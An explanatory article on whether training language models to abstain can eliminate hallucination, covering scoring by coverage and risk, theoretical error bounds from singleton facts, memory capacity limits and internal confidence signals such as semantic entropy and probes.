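# Whether teaching language models to abstain can eliminate hallucination, and what architectures would be needed

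## What hallucination and abstention are, and what it would mean to eliminate one with the other

A language model is a program that takes in text and estimates what comes next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on language models. A model works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. To answer a question, it computes a probability for every possible next token, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation.

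Developers build a model in two stages. During pretraining, the model predicts the next token throughout a very large collection of text, and an automatic procedure adjusts its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make the token that actually came next more probable. The result is a base model, which continues documents. Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant that answers questions and follows instructions, often by rewarding the kinds of response that people rate highly. Neither stage adds a step in which the model checks a statement against the world. Sharpton, Davis and Alexiev (2026) tell life scientists in *A practical risk framework for large language model use* that a base model has no mechanism for verifying truth and no access to anything outside its training data. Many products now add web search and other tools. A model's parametric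 knowledge is what it can state from its weights alone, without such tools.

Hallucination, the best-known failure of language models, is easy to reproduce. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, an openly available model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. His birthday is in autumn, but in three attempts the model answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January.

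A hallucination is a plausible falsehood that a language model states confidently. Plausible falsehoods can mislead people in a way that gibberish does not. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), for example, describes lawyers who were fined $5,000 after trusting court cases that a model had invented. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) counts an error as a hallucination only if it lacks a suitable hedge, and treats a hedged error as a hypothesis offered to the reader. The annotation rules of *HalluScore* (2026), a question-answering test, likewise do not count a cautious answer as a hallucination. Tests made of short factual questions usually ignore this distinction and report the share of wrong answers as the hallucination rate.

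### Errors of other kinds

*A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) traces the word "hallucination" to machine translation, where it meant output unrelated to the source sentence. Summarisation researchers then used it for claims that the source document did not support, even if those claims were true. It came to mean falsehood about the world only when people began asking models open questions. These meanings can still conflict, as when a passage states that Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street and a model, asked where Holmes lives, replies that he is fictional and has no real address. The reply is a hallucination by the summarisation standard because it contradicts the passage, even though it is true and so meets the standard for open question answering. Liu and colleagues conclude that any definition needs a stated reference for judging claims. When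 a model answers a factual question without a document, that reference is the real world.

Three neighbouring kinds of error need separating from hallucination in this sense, because abstention would do little for them.

One kind of hallucination is contradicting a supplied document. For example, a model might write that a company exceeded analysts' expectations when the article it is summarizing reports that the company missed them. The model had the correct information in its input. Much of the literature calls this "intrinsic" hallucination, and calls falsehoods about the wider world "extrinsic". In this example, the reader needs a faithful summary, and "I don't know" would be a poor substitute.

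Errors copied from a source are harder to classify. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model whose training data end in September 2023. Asked after the 2024 Paris games when the latest Summer Olympics took place, the model answers Tokyo, 2021. The answer is wrong but consistent with the training data, so *HalluLens* does not count it as a hallucination. It does count a model's description of Storyhouse, a Hong Kong bookstore that does not exist. Not everyone uses this definition, and a grader who compares answers with the facts will mark both as false. The difference in cause matters for abstention because a widely repeated mistake can have as much support in the training data as a widely repeated truth, so even a model with a perfect record of what it had learned would go on repeating the mistake.

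Models can also hallucinate through errors in reasoning. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, it answered 2 or 3 in ten trials. Its training wasn't missing any fact it needed, but it handles the word in chunks such as "EEP" and "SEE", which hide the individual letters. DeepSeek-R1, a related model that writes out intermediate steps before answering, spelled the word letter by letter and correctly answered 1, so more computation fixed the error without abstention.

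Excluding these leaves fabrication, in which the model gives an answer where training supplied little or nothing, as with the invented birthday and the invented bookstore. "I don't know" is the natural replacement for such answers.

### Abstention and how to score it

Abstention means declining to answer, for example by saying "I don't know". The survey *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024) lists three grounds for it: nobody could answer the question as posed, the model is too likely to be wrong, or an answer would do harm. The third is a separate issue from hallucination. The survey also describes partial abstentions, such as "I can't answer the question, but I suppose the answer might be...", which are hard to separate from hedged answers. An abstention is never a hallucination, though it may be unhelpful to a user who wanted an answer.

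The idea of abstaining is much older than language models. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) applied it to programs that label photographs. The paper describes such a system as two functions, one that produces a label and one that decides whether to release it or output "don't know". Two numbers measure how the pair performs, and both apply unchanged to question answering.

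If a system answers A out of N questions and gets W of them wrong, its coverage is the fraction of questions it answers, c = A/N, and its risk is the fraction of its answers that are wrong, r = W/A. Accuracy over all questions is then c(1 − r), and the hallucination rate over all questions is c × r.

*Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of how these scores can rank the same two systems differently. One model answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of those right, while another answers 80% and gets 90% of those right.

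| Score | Cautious model | Forthcoming model |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 5% | 80% |
| Risk | 1% | 10% |
| Accuracy over all questions | 4.95% | 72% |
| Hallucination rate over all questions | 0.05% | 8% |
| Accuracy minus hallucination rate | 4.9 points | 64 points |

Over 10,000 questions, the cautious model gives 5 false answers and 495 true ones, while the forthcoming model gives 800 false answers and 7,200 true ones. The cautious model scores better on risk and hallucination rate but much worse on accuracy and on accuracy minus hallucination rate.

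The disagreement arises because each score counts abstentions differently. Accuracy treats an abstention the same as a wrong answer, the hallucination rate treats it the same as a right answer, and accuracy minus the hallucination rate places it halfway between them. A developer can therefore lower the hallucination rate without improving the model. For example, withholding half the answers at random halves the rate but leaves risk unchanged on average. However, risk leaves out the unanswered questions.

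None of the scores in the table shows which model is better at choosing when to abstain. The forthcoming model might also reach 99% if it gave only the 5% of answers it was most confident in. To find out, Zhang and colleagues compare risk at the same coverage. If a system has an adjustable threshold, one can plot its risk at every coverage to get a risk–coverage curve, and a lower curve means a better system.

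Real systems show the same pattern as the invented pair. OpenAI's post *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) gives results for two of its smaller models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, abstained on 1% of the questions, answered 24% correctly and got 75% wrong. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini abstained on 52%, answered 22% correctly and got 26% wrong. The older model has slightly higher accuracy, even though it made almost three times as many errors. The risk, meaning the share of given answers that were wrong, was about 76% for the older model and still about 54% for the newer one.

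Abstaining well requires a confidence signal, which is any quantity, inside the model or computed from its outputs, that helps predict whether an answer is correct. The usual measure of a signal's quality is AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the chance that it ranks a random correct answer above a random wrong one. Suppose a model gives two correct answers with confidence 0.9 and 0.6, and two wrong ones with 0.7 and 0.3. The correct answer has the higher confidence in three of the four possible pairs of a correct and a wrong answer, so the AUROC is 0.75. A useless signal has an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect one has an AUROC of 1.

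Abstention requires the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, which people often confuse with calibration. A model is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy over many answers. For example, 60% of the answers it gives with 60% confidence are right. Yona and colleagues point out that a model could assign a confidence of 0.6 to every answer, be right 60% of the time, and be perfectly calibrated, even though its scores would not help distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

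### Three senses of "eliminate"

A model that says "I don't know" to everything never hallucinates. Kalai and colleagues give a slightly less trivial example of a program with a database of questions and answers and a calculator, which can give the chemical symbol for gold and the sum of 3 and 8, and says "I don't know" to everything else. Abstention eliminates hallucination in both cases, but in a sense too trivial to be of much interest. "Eliminate" can mean at least three things.

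In the weakest sense, eliminating hallucination means giving no false answers, however few questions the model answers. The silent model meets this standard, as does the program with the database. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* notes that language models commonly give every possible string some positive probability. A model that samples its output from such a distribution will sometimes, if only very rarely, produce a falsehood, so reaching exactly zero requires something more rigid than sampling.

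In the demanding sense, eliminating hallucination means giving no false answers at useful coverage. No agreed figure makes coverage useful, but a natural yardstick is the share of questions the model would get right if forced to answer them all. If that share is 60%, perfect abstention would keep every correct answer and withhold every wrong one, giving 60% coverage at zero risk. Useful coverage means coming reasonably near that ceiling. Most people have this sense in mind when they ask for a chatbot that does not make things up, and it is not obviously absurd. *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification* (El-Yaniv and Wiener, 2010) showed that some classifiers can reach zero errors by abstaining, while rejecting fewer and fewer cases as training data accumulate. The result assumes that the labels contain no mistakes and that the true rule is among those the learner considers,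 so it does not apply to birthdays, which follow no rule.

In the practical sense, eliminating hallucination means keeping its rate below a stated tolerance. Geifman and El-Yaniv's method lets the user set a maximum risk and a small probability of exceeding it. The method sorts labelled examples by confidence and searches for a threshold at which a statistical bound on the risk falls below that maximum. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, it guaranteed a 2% error rate with 99.9% probability while still covering almost 60% of the images. A prediction counted as correct if the true label was among the program's five best guesses. The guarantee holds only if future cases come from the same source as the labelled ones, which is a strong assumption for a chatbot that anyone can ask anything.

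Testing alone can establish elimination only in this last sense. Under the bound that Geifman and El-Yaniv use, 300 answers without an error show with 95% confidence that a system's risk is below about 1%, but not that it is zero. Anyone who claims zero risk at useful coverage needs an argument about how the system works.

### The argument under test

According to a well-known argument, abstention cannot reduce hallucination to zero. In Sharpton and colleagues' version, hallucination is an inherent consequence of generating plausible text instead of retrieving verified information, not a malfunction. They add that the model provides no reliable signal to mark its inventions. That claim is probably too strong if it covers the model's internal workings, and the argument doesn't need it to. Yona and colleagues accept that researchers can extract well-calibrated confidence scores from models,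 but doubt that the scores can completely separate truth from error.

The strongest form of the argument therefore starts from the premise that the signals exist. Training produces weights that assign high probability to likely text, but they contain no list of the facts that the model can state reliably. The model has to decide whether to abstain by estimating whether its answer would be right, and that estimate comes from the same weights as the answer. Abstention training, which changes the weights so that the model itself decides when to abstain, can make the estimate more accurate and make the model act on it. But some false answers will still score as high as true ones, so no threshold separates the two. To withhold every false answer, the model would also have to withhold a great many correct ones. Training a model to abstain can thus reduce fabrication but not eliminate it.

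Abstention can eliminate hallucination in the weakest sense, and whether it can do so to within a tolerance depends on the tolerance chosen. The argument is against the claim that it can reach zero hallucination at useful coverage. Yona and colleagues offer their central premise, that models may be unable to separate truths from errors perfectly, as a conjecture. They acknowledge a rival position, that models do represent truth internally and researchers merely lack good enough tools to read it. The argument could also fail because a developer might supply the missing list.

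Opponents deny that hallucination is inherent. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, trace it to training objectives and to tests that reward guessing. OpenAI concludes in its post that hallucination is not inevitable, because a model can abstain when uncertain.

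## Why a text predictor is not a database, and how false statements follow from its training

The case against abstention begins with the premise that a trained model contains no list of the facts it can state reliably. A database is such a list. Searching a table of birthdays for Adam Kalai returns either his date of birth or, if he has no row, an empty result. Because an empty result is distinct from a date, a program using the database can report "no record found".

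A language model has no equivalent of a database's empty result. Its last stage, the output layer, assigns a score to every token in the model's vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities with the softmax formula. If token i has the score z_i, its probability is e^(z_i) divided by the sum of e^(z_j) over all tokens j. Every token gets a positive probability, and the probabilities always add up to one. Three tokens with scores of 2, 1 and 0 get probabilities of 67%, 24% and 9%. Scores of −8, −9 and −10 give the same percentages, because only the differences between scores matter. So even if a question asked for a date and every date scored poorly because nothing in training matched the question, the output layer would still produce a full set of probabilities to pick from.

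The model can still output "I don't know", but it has to divide probability between that answer and the dates. When Kalai and colleagues asked three chatbots what PGGB stands for, ChatGPT answered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", Claude named an investment fund and DeepSeek replied "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three were wrong, whereas a table of acronyms with no entry for PGGB would have returned nothing.

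### How weights hold facts

Each training step slightly adjusts a great many weights, and the same weights help to predict many different texts, so each fact does not get a place of its own. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) summarises earlier research that traced much factual recall to the feed-forward layers, which process one token position at a time. These layers work roughly like a key-value memory, in which a pattern in the preceding text is the key and a match makes particular next tokens more probable. Researchers have located and edited individual facts in these layers. But the layers are not a separate fact store, since *Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2024) found that models without them still stored almost as much, given enough repetition in training.

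To measure how much a model can store, Allen-Zhu and Li trained models only on biographies of up to 20 million invented people, each with a birth date, birth city, university, field of study, employer and place of work. Because the facts were random, they could calculate how many bits of information a model must hold to reproduce them as accurately as it did. Models stored about 2 bits per parameter (a parameter is one weight) after 1,000 exposures to each fact, and about 1 bit after 100 exposures. Picking one day out of 365 takes about 8.5 bits, so a birthday takes roughly four parameters to store at the higher rate, not counting the name it belongs to. By the same estimate, a model with 7 billion parameters could hold more knowledge than the English Wikipedia and English-language textbooks combined.

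Real training text is less favourable for storing facts. In another experiment, seven-eighths of the training tokens were filler, and capacity for the useful facts fell by a factor of 20 when the model saw each one 100 times. Putting a special marker in front of the useful text reduced the loss to a factor of two. How well a model stores a fact therefore depends on both how often the fact appears and what else the model is learning.

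Later measurements give figures of the same order. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, trained models on random data, which contain no patterns to learn, and found that the models could memorize at most about 3.6 bits per parameter. Li asked 93 openly available models, with between 135 million and 1.6 trillion parameters, up to 1,400 questions of increasing obscurity. Accuracy rose in nearly a straight line with the logarithm of model size, though Li had dropped questions that a stronger reference model got wrong and a weaker one got right, which probably makes the line look straighter than it is. Newer models did not measurably outperform older ones of the same size, although small models have improved greatly at reasoning. A fact such as a founding date can't be worked out from other knowledge, so better training methods do little to reduce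 the space needed to store it.

The effect of repetition also shows up in models trained on ordinary web text. *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (Kandpal, Deng and colleagues, 2022) counted the training documents that mentioned both the subject of a trivia question and its answer. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, answered about 25% of questions correctly when there were around 10 such documents, and more than 55% when there were around 10,000. The rare questions don't seem to be harder in themselves, since people with access to the background text did best on them. The researchers also deleted the relevant documents for a sample of questions and retrained a smaller model from scratch. Its accuracy fell sharply on questions that had many relevant documents before the deletion, which is good evidence that repetition causes the difference.

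A language model can also store a fact and fail to retrieve it. A database that records which band first played at the Boardwalk club can be searched by band or by club. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. It counted a fact as stored if the model could supply it when shown the passage that led up to it, and as known if the model could also answer four questions about it, two of them reversed. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95–98% of the facts, but without intermediate reasoning they failed to recall 25–33% of them. Part of this gap comes from the definitions, because a fact needed only one success to count as stored but four to count as known. But the failures clustered on rare facts and reversed questions, and the models had no special trouble with reversed questions when they could choose from a list of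 answers.

### From "is it valid?" to a bound on errors

Limited capacity and unreliable recall explain why a model may lack an answer, but not why it gives a false one instead of abstaining. Kalai and colleagues explain the false answers with a theorem about pretraining, which they prove by comparing the task of generating text with the task of judging whether a given text is valid.

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" divides a finite set of plausible texts into valid texts, V, and errors, E. It assumes that the training data contain only valid texts, so a model cannot have copied its errors from them. It then defines a yes-or-no test called "Is-It-Valid". Half of the test items are valid texts sampled from the training distribution, and the other half are errors picked uniformly at random.

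Any language model can take this test, because it assigns a probability to every text. If that probability is above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of errors, the text counts as valid, and otherwise it counts as an error. Let M be the share of test items that this rule misclassifies, and let G be the share of the model's own generated texts that are errors. Theorem 1 is:

G ≥ 2M − |V|/|E| − δ

The term |V|/|E| is the number of valid texts divided by the number of errors. It is small when errors far outnumber valid texts, as with birthdays, where each person has one correct date and 364 incorrect ones. The term δ measures miscalibration at the threshold 1/|E|. It is the difference between the total probability the model gives to all texts it rates above that threshold and the total probability of those texts in the training distribution.

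The proof deals separately with texts above and below the threshold. Each error above it has a probability of at least 1/|E| in the model's output but only 1/(2|E|) in the test, so these errors add at least twice as much to G as to M. Below the threshold, the rule's mistakes are valid texts to which the model gives too little probability. If the model is calibrated, it gives the texts below the threshold the same total probability as the training distribution does. Each valid text among them has a probability of at most 1/|E|, so together they account for at most |V|/|E| of that total, and the rest must go to errors.

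Suppose a model must state the birthdays of 1,000 people, none of whose birthdays appeared in its training data. There are 1,000 true statements and 364,000 false ones. The model has no basis for preferring any date, so it gives each statement a probability of 1/365,000, just below the threshold of 1/364,000. The rule therefore rejects every statement and misclassifies the true half of the test, so M is one half. No statement is above the threshold, so δ is zero. The theorem then gives G ≥ 1 − 1/364, or 99.7%. The actual error rate is 364/365, which is also 99.7%.

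The result depends on δ being small, and the usual training objective, cross-entropy, tends to make it so. Cross-entropy is the average of −log(probability) over the training texts, so training lowers it by making those texts more probable. Suppose a model gives 80% of its probability to the texts it rates above the threshold, but those texts make up only 70% of the training distribution, so δ is 0.1. Slightly scaling down the probabilities of all those texts, and scaling up the rest to compensate, would reduce the loss. Kalai and colleagues show that the magnitude of the loss's rate of change under this scaling is exactly δ. Once the loss is at a minimum, this scaling can't reduce it further, so δ must be near zero if the model is flexible enough to make the adjustment.

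For the same reason, adding abstentions to the training data would not be enough. A calibrated model learns to produce "I don't know" about as often as the phrase appears in its training texts. Those abstentions reflect what the writers did not know, which has little to do with the gaps in what the model has learned.

### Facts that appear only once

Theorem 1 connects errors to misclassification but does not predict how much misclassification will occur. For facts that follow no pattern, Theorem 3 gives an estimate based on counts from the training data. It assumes that each question has one correct answer, chosen at random from a set of possible answers and independently of every other question. It also allows abstentions as responses in the training data.

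A singleton fact is one that appears exactly once in the training data. The singleton rate, sr, is the number of singletons divided by the number of training examples, N. It is useful because the fraction of a sample made up of items seen only once is a good estimate of the chance that the next item will be new, an idea of Alan Turing's that I. J. Good published in 1953. Suppose that in 1,000 mentions of birthdays, 800 concern people who come up repeatedly and 200 concern people who come up once. The next mention then has about a 20% chance of concerning somebody new.

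For somebody new, training has supplied nothing. In the supplement to their paper, Kalai and colleagues prove this part by noting that the model's output cannot depend on an answer it never saw, so one may as well imagine drawing that answer at random after training has finished. The Is-It-Valid rule can then do no better than chance on these questions on average, and doubling its error rate gives roughly the whole probability of meeting an unseen fact. With 99% probability, the result is:

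G ≥ sr − 2/|E_c| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here |E_c| is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question, which is 364 for birthdays. If 20% of birthday facts are singletons, a pretrained model should therefore hallucinate on at least about 20% of birthday facts. The bound can be well below 20% because the third term shrinks slowly as the training set grows. With δ at zero, the lower bound on the error rate is 7.7% for a million training examples and 18.9% for a billion.

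The errors this bound counts concern people who never appeared in training, and the singletons only indicate how many such people there are. The supplement also describes a calibrated model that memorises every answer it sees, including the singletons, and so answers all of those questions correctly whenever it doesn't abstain. On unseen questions it abstains as often as the training distribution does and otherwise guesses at random. Its error rate is almost exactly the singleton rate, which shows that the bound is close to the best possible. Real models are worse than this one. If storage is already poor after 100 exposures, as Allen-Zhu and Li found, a model will probably get many singletons wrong too, and the theorem does not count those errors.

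### What the bound leaves out

The theorem gives only a minimum error rate, so it predicts nothing when the singleton rate is zero. Country capitals appear often in training data and models rarely get them wrong, but the bound would hold even if models constantly got them wrong. The theorem also assumes that people ask about facts in the same proportions as the training data mention them. Kalai and colleagues call this assumption unrealistic and expect more errors when it fails.

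More important for abstention, the bound constrains the error rate only when δ is small. Suppose a model answers "I don't know" to everything, but only 5% of its training examples were abstentions. It gives a probability of 1 to a response that should have 0.05, so δ is 0.95, which cancels the rest of the formula and leaves no minimum error rate. Post-training can move a model in this direction because the model no longer has to match the distribution of the training text. Kalai and colleagues reprint OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, which show that the model was well calibrated after pretraining and less so after reinforcement learning. In a talk on the work of Kalai and colleagues, Santosh Vempala said that post-training could in principle reduce hallucination to zero. That is true, but the always-abstaining model also reaches zero, and the theorem doesn't show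 what share of questions a more useful model would still answer.

In the theorem, a model is "calibrated" if it gives highly rated statements as much probability as the training text does. A model that abstains whenever it is unsure is not calibrated in this sense, but it can still be calibrated in the usual sense, with confidence that matches its accuracy. The theorem therefore does not rule out a model that hallucinates less and still gives accurate confidence estimates.

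### Tests of the singleton relation

In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, Miao and Kearns (2025) ran the first experiments on the link between singletons, calibration and hallucination. They began with bigram models, which choose each item based only on the one before it. Each model trained on 10,000 film records listing an actor, co-star, title, director, genre and year, then generated 10,000 of its own. They set the singleton rate by varying how often training records repeated. As that rate went from 0% to 100%, the share of generated records that were false rose roughly in a straight line from about 0% to about 50%.

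This supports the direction of the theory more than its exact numbers. A perfectly calibrated model would approach 100% false records when every fact is a singleton. The bigram models became less calibrated as singletons increased, which lowers the theorem's minimum rate of false records, so a rate of 50% is consistent with it. Miao and Kearns found that the exact relationship varied with model type and size, and treated the formula as a guide. A bigram model can also splice records together, for example by following one film's genre with another film's year, so some of the rise may have little to do with missing facts.

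The researchers then fine-tuned four models from two older families, T5 and GPT-2, training them further on a narrower set of data made up of invented biographies. Fewer singletons again meant fewer hallucinations. The researchers also tested the role of calibration by repeating some examples. In one T5 model, repeating 5% of the examples ten times near the end of training cut hallucination by about 40% without reducing accuracy on direct questions. The same treatment increased hallucination in the GPT-2 models, where repetition reduced it only when it came first, and by just 8–10%. Overconfidence about a few facts probably made T5 more likely to generate those facts and less likely to generate doubtful ones, which would lower the error rate without teaching the model anything new. The journal that published the study lists Kalai and Vempala as the study's reviewers. They knew the theory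 well, but they also had a stake in the results.

Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues ran a more recent test, with larger models and a real scientific task, in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026). They fine-tuned an OpenAI model with 20 billion parameters to propose chemical formulas for materials with given properties. They counted a training example as a singleton if no other example contained the same combination of elements, which is looser than the theorem's definition. When they tested the model on unseen materials from the same collection as its training data, more singletons led to more false formulas and also to more correct ones.

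Neither study tested pretraining on ordinary text, where it is hard to count how often each fact appears. Turing's estimate itself holds up fairly well there. *Forking* (2026) compared it with how often known words were followed by a word that had never followed them in training. The estimate tracked the trend closely but was 6–14% too low. If facts behave like word sequences, the singleton rate slightly understates how much a model has never seen.

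Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, argue that the original version of the theory needs to assume only "innovation" to predict hallucination, meaning that the model produces statements that were not in its training data. Researchers can measure innovation directly, whereas they have to estimate calibration and the share of unseen facts. A model that only repeated error-free training texts would never hallucinate, but it would not be very useful.

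### Invented citations

Invented references to books and articles seem to contradict the singleton theory. Publications are rarely singletons, because authors list them on websites and in CVs and other authors cite them, so under the theory the minimum error rate should be low. Yet when Kalai and colleagues asked ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Meta's Llama for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation, each gave a different wrong title and a different wrong year. Two of the models also named the wrong university.

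The theorem sets only a minimum error rate, so a high error rate does not contradict it, even when that minimum is low. Kalai and colleagues suggest that the errors may occur because the network represents facts poorly, even though those facts appeared often enough in the training data. They argue that a database of publication titles filled from the same data would be more reliable. Their clearest example of a poor model is a trigram model, which predicts each word from the two before it. Given "She lost it and was completely out of", it uses only "out of", so it cannot determine whether "her mind" or "his mind" should follow. If this sentence and the matching one about "he" are equally common, the model will be wrong at least half the time, however much text it trains on.

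Modern networks do not have that weakness, and Kalai and colleagues do not test which weakness they might have instead. The research on storage suggests some candidates. BLOOM correctly answered only a quarter of the questions supported by ten documents, which would be plenty for a database. A citation also requires several exact details. If a model gets each of five details right 90% of the time, and the mistakes are independent, the whole citation is correct only 59% of the time.

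Guo and Li (2026), in *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality*, offer a more general explanation that doesn't depend on missing data. They imagine a model that has seen every true fact and only has to tell those facts from plausible false statements, but has limited memory. A similar problem arises with Bloom filters, which are compact data structures for checking whether an item belongs to a set. A Bloom filter takes much less space than the full list and never rejects a real member, but it accepts some items that don't belong.

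Guo and Li prove that when true facts are a tiny fraction of all plausible statements, a system that accepts every true fact and wrongly accepts a fraction ε of the false statements needs at least log₂(1/ε) bits of memory per fact. That is about 10 bits if it accepts one false statement in 1,000 and about 20 bits if it accepts one in a million. If there are a million plausible titles that an author never wrote, a system that accepts one false statement in 1,000 would accept a thousand of them. By the same theorem, letting the system reject a tenth of the true facts lowers the requirement at one in 1,000 only from about 10 bits to 8.5.

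Guo and Li also work out the best use of limited memory for a system that estimates how likely each statement is to be true, when cross-entropy measures its errors. The optimal system gives the same high confidence to all the true facts and some false statements, and rejects the other false statements. Guo and Li saw this tendency in small models trained on random strings and in larger ones fine-tuned on real ISBNs, the numbers that identify books. This is a more serious problem for abstention than unseen facts, because no confidence threshold can separate true statements from false ones with the same score. How far this applies to a large commercial model is uncertain. Such a model has a great deal of memory, but it also needs that memory for language and reasoning, and nobody knows how much is left for any one kind of fact.

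### Where the database contrast holds and where it overreaches

A database has a separate output for "not found", and pretraining does not give a language model one. A database also stores a title exactly after one entry, while a language model may fail to reproduce it exactly even after ten appearances in the training data.

A language model's output layer does not force it to hallucinate. Its probabilities must add up to one, but they can all go to "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues describe a program with a question-and-answer database and a calculator that meets their formal definition of a language model, including probabilities that add up to one, and never hallucinates. The pressure towards false statements comes from training a model to match a distribution of text it has only partly seen, and from having too little memory for what it has seen. A model without a list of what it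 knows may still carry internal signs of which answers it lacks.

Databases can also be wrong. If someone enters a wrong date, the database will return it every time. An empty result shows only that the table has no such row. Even a system built for lookup, such as a Bloom filter, will accept some false entries if it has to save enough space.

Comparing a text predictor to a database also leaves out what only the text predictor can do. According to Uzunoglu and colleagues, Kalai and Vempala's original version of the theory separates arbitrary facts, such as the year a novel came out, from systematic ones, such as 2.345754 being less than 8.754. A model can get a systematic fact right without having seen it, because it has learned the rule. Uzunoglu and colleagues argue that scientific discoveries fit neither category cleanly, because they often start as guesses that the training data make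 plausible but do not settle, like the new chemical formulas in their experiment. If half of such guesses are true, the model produces one hallucination for every discovery. A system that returned nothing whenever it lacked a stored record would avoid those hallucinations but also miss the discoveries.

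## The signals a model carries of its own ignorance

A model can provide evidence about whether a particular answer is right even if it has no list of its facts. Researchers have derived such confidence signals from the probabilities of the tokens the model picks, its own rating of the answer, the agreement among repeated answers to the same question, and the network's internal activations.

### How each signal is computed

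Token probability takes almost no extra computation to obtain, because the model calculates it anyway. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before it. If the three tokens of an answer have probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, the answer has a probability of 0.36. Long answers get low products because they are long, so researchers often average the logarithms of the token probabilities instead, which here corresponds to a probability of 0.71 per token. Averaging doesn't solve the problem that the same answer can be phrased in different ways. "Paris", "It's Paris" and "France's capital is Paris" divide the probability between them, so each can look doubtful even if the model never names another city.

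*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) avoided this problem by asking the model to judge its own answers. The model first answers a question. A second prompt repeats the question with the proposed answer and asks whether that answer is (A) True or (B) False. The probability the model assigns to "(A)", called P(True), is the confidence signal. Without worked examples in the prompt, most scores were close to 50% and poorly calibrated. Twenty examples improved the calibration. Showing the model five of its own sampled answers before asking about one of them made its judgments of short answers more accurate.

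The same researchers also trained a model to predict from the question alone whether it would answer correctly. They sampled 30 answers to each trivia question and trained an extra output, called P(IK) for "I know", to predict the share that were right. For an obscure question about which state's rodeo hall of fame opened in 2013, P(IK) was 18%. It rose to 78% when a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame preceded the question. On new trivia questions, the AUROC was 0.864. On kinds of task absent from its training, it ranged from 0.928 for arithmetic down to 0.606 for completing stories, so a signal that works well on one kind of question can be nearly useless on another.

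Semantic entropy measures how much a model's answers disagree in meaning. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, randomly sampled ten answers to each question from a model. Another language model then grouped the answers, putting two in the same group if each implied the other. The semantic entropy is the sum of −p ln p over all the groups, where p is each group's share of the probability. When token probabilities are unavailable, using each group's share of the answers works about as well. Calculated this way, the entropy is zero if all ten answers to a birthday question name the same day, 0.61 if seven name one day and three name another, and 2.30 if all ten differ.

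This signal can raise false alarms and miss errors. Asked when BSkyB's digital service began, one model answered "1998" in some samples and "1 October 1998" in others. The grouping step treated these as different answers, which caused a false alarm. If a model repeats the same falsehood in all ten samples, the entropy is zero and the error goes undetected. Farquhar and colleagues therefore claim to detect only confabulations, meaning wrong answers that vary arbitrarily between samples.

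A probe is a small classifier that takes a model's hidden states as input and estimates whether its answer is correct. A hidden state is the long list of numbers that a layer uses to represent a token. The simplest probe multiplies each number by a learned coefficient, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability that the answer is correct. Training a probe requires access to the network's internals and a set of answers already marked right or wrong.

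Farquhar and colleagues compared all four signals on six open models and five sets of questions.

| Signal | What it needs | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy from token probabilities | Repeated answers and their token probabilities | 0.691 |
| P(True) | Repeated answers and a prompt with marked examples | 0.698 |
| Hidden-state probe | The network's internals and marked answers | 0.687 |
| Semantic entropy | Repeated answers and a model to compare them | 0.790 |

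The models were from 2023, and P(True) seemed to improve with size, so the ranking may not hold for newer systems. The probe also did worse when its training questions came from a different source than the test questions. More recent work gives little reason to expect a large advantage from reading a model's internals. *Confidence Without Cause* (2026) tried to predict which physics problems would expose a model's reliance on shortcuts. A probe reached an AUROC of about 0.76, against 0.727 for an entropy-based signal that needed much less compute. With only 135 groups of problems, the difference was well within the margin of error.

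### Recognising a name

Some signals inside a model respond to whether a name is familiar. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) asked Google's Gemma 2 and Meta's Llama 3.1 about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They classed an entity as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that rewrites a hidden state as a sum of a few directions from a large set, each of which often matches a recognisable concept. Across all four types of entity, some directions were active almost only for known entities and others almost only for unknown ones. In the smallest Gemma model, one direction responded to "Michael Jordan" and the Beatles' "Yellow Submarine", and another to "Michael Joordan" and "Turquoise Submarine".

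Artificially strengthening these directions tested whether the model uses them. Strengthening the "unknown" direction made the small Gemma model decline almost all of 100 questions about unknown entities, as well as a question about a famous basketball player. It also weakened the links through which later layers normally pull facts from the position of the name. Strengthening the "known" direction made the model invent facts about Wilson Brown, a nonexistent player it had previously declined to discuss. All the directions came from the base model but controlled abstention in the chat model, so post-training probably connected abstention to an existing recognition mechanism. The effects were smaller in the larger models.

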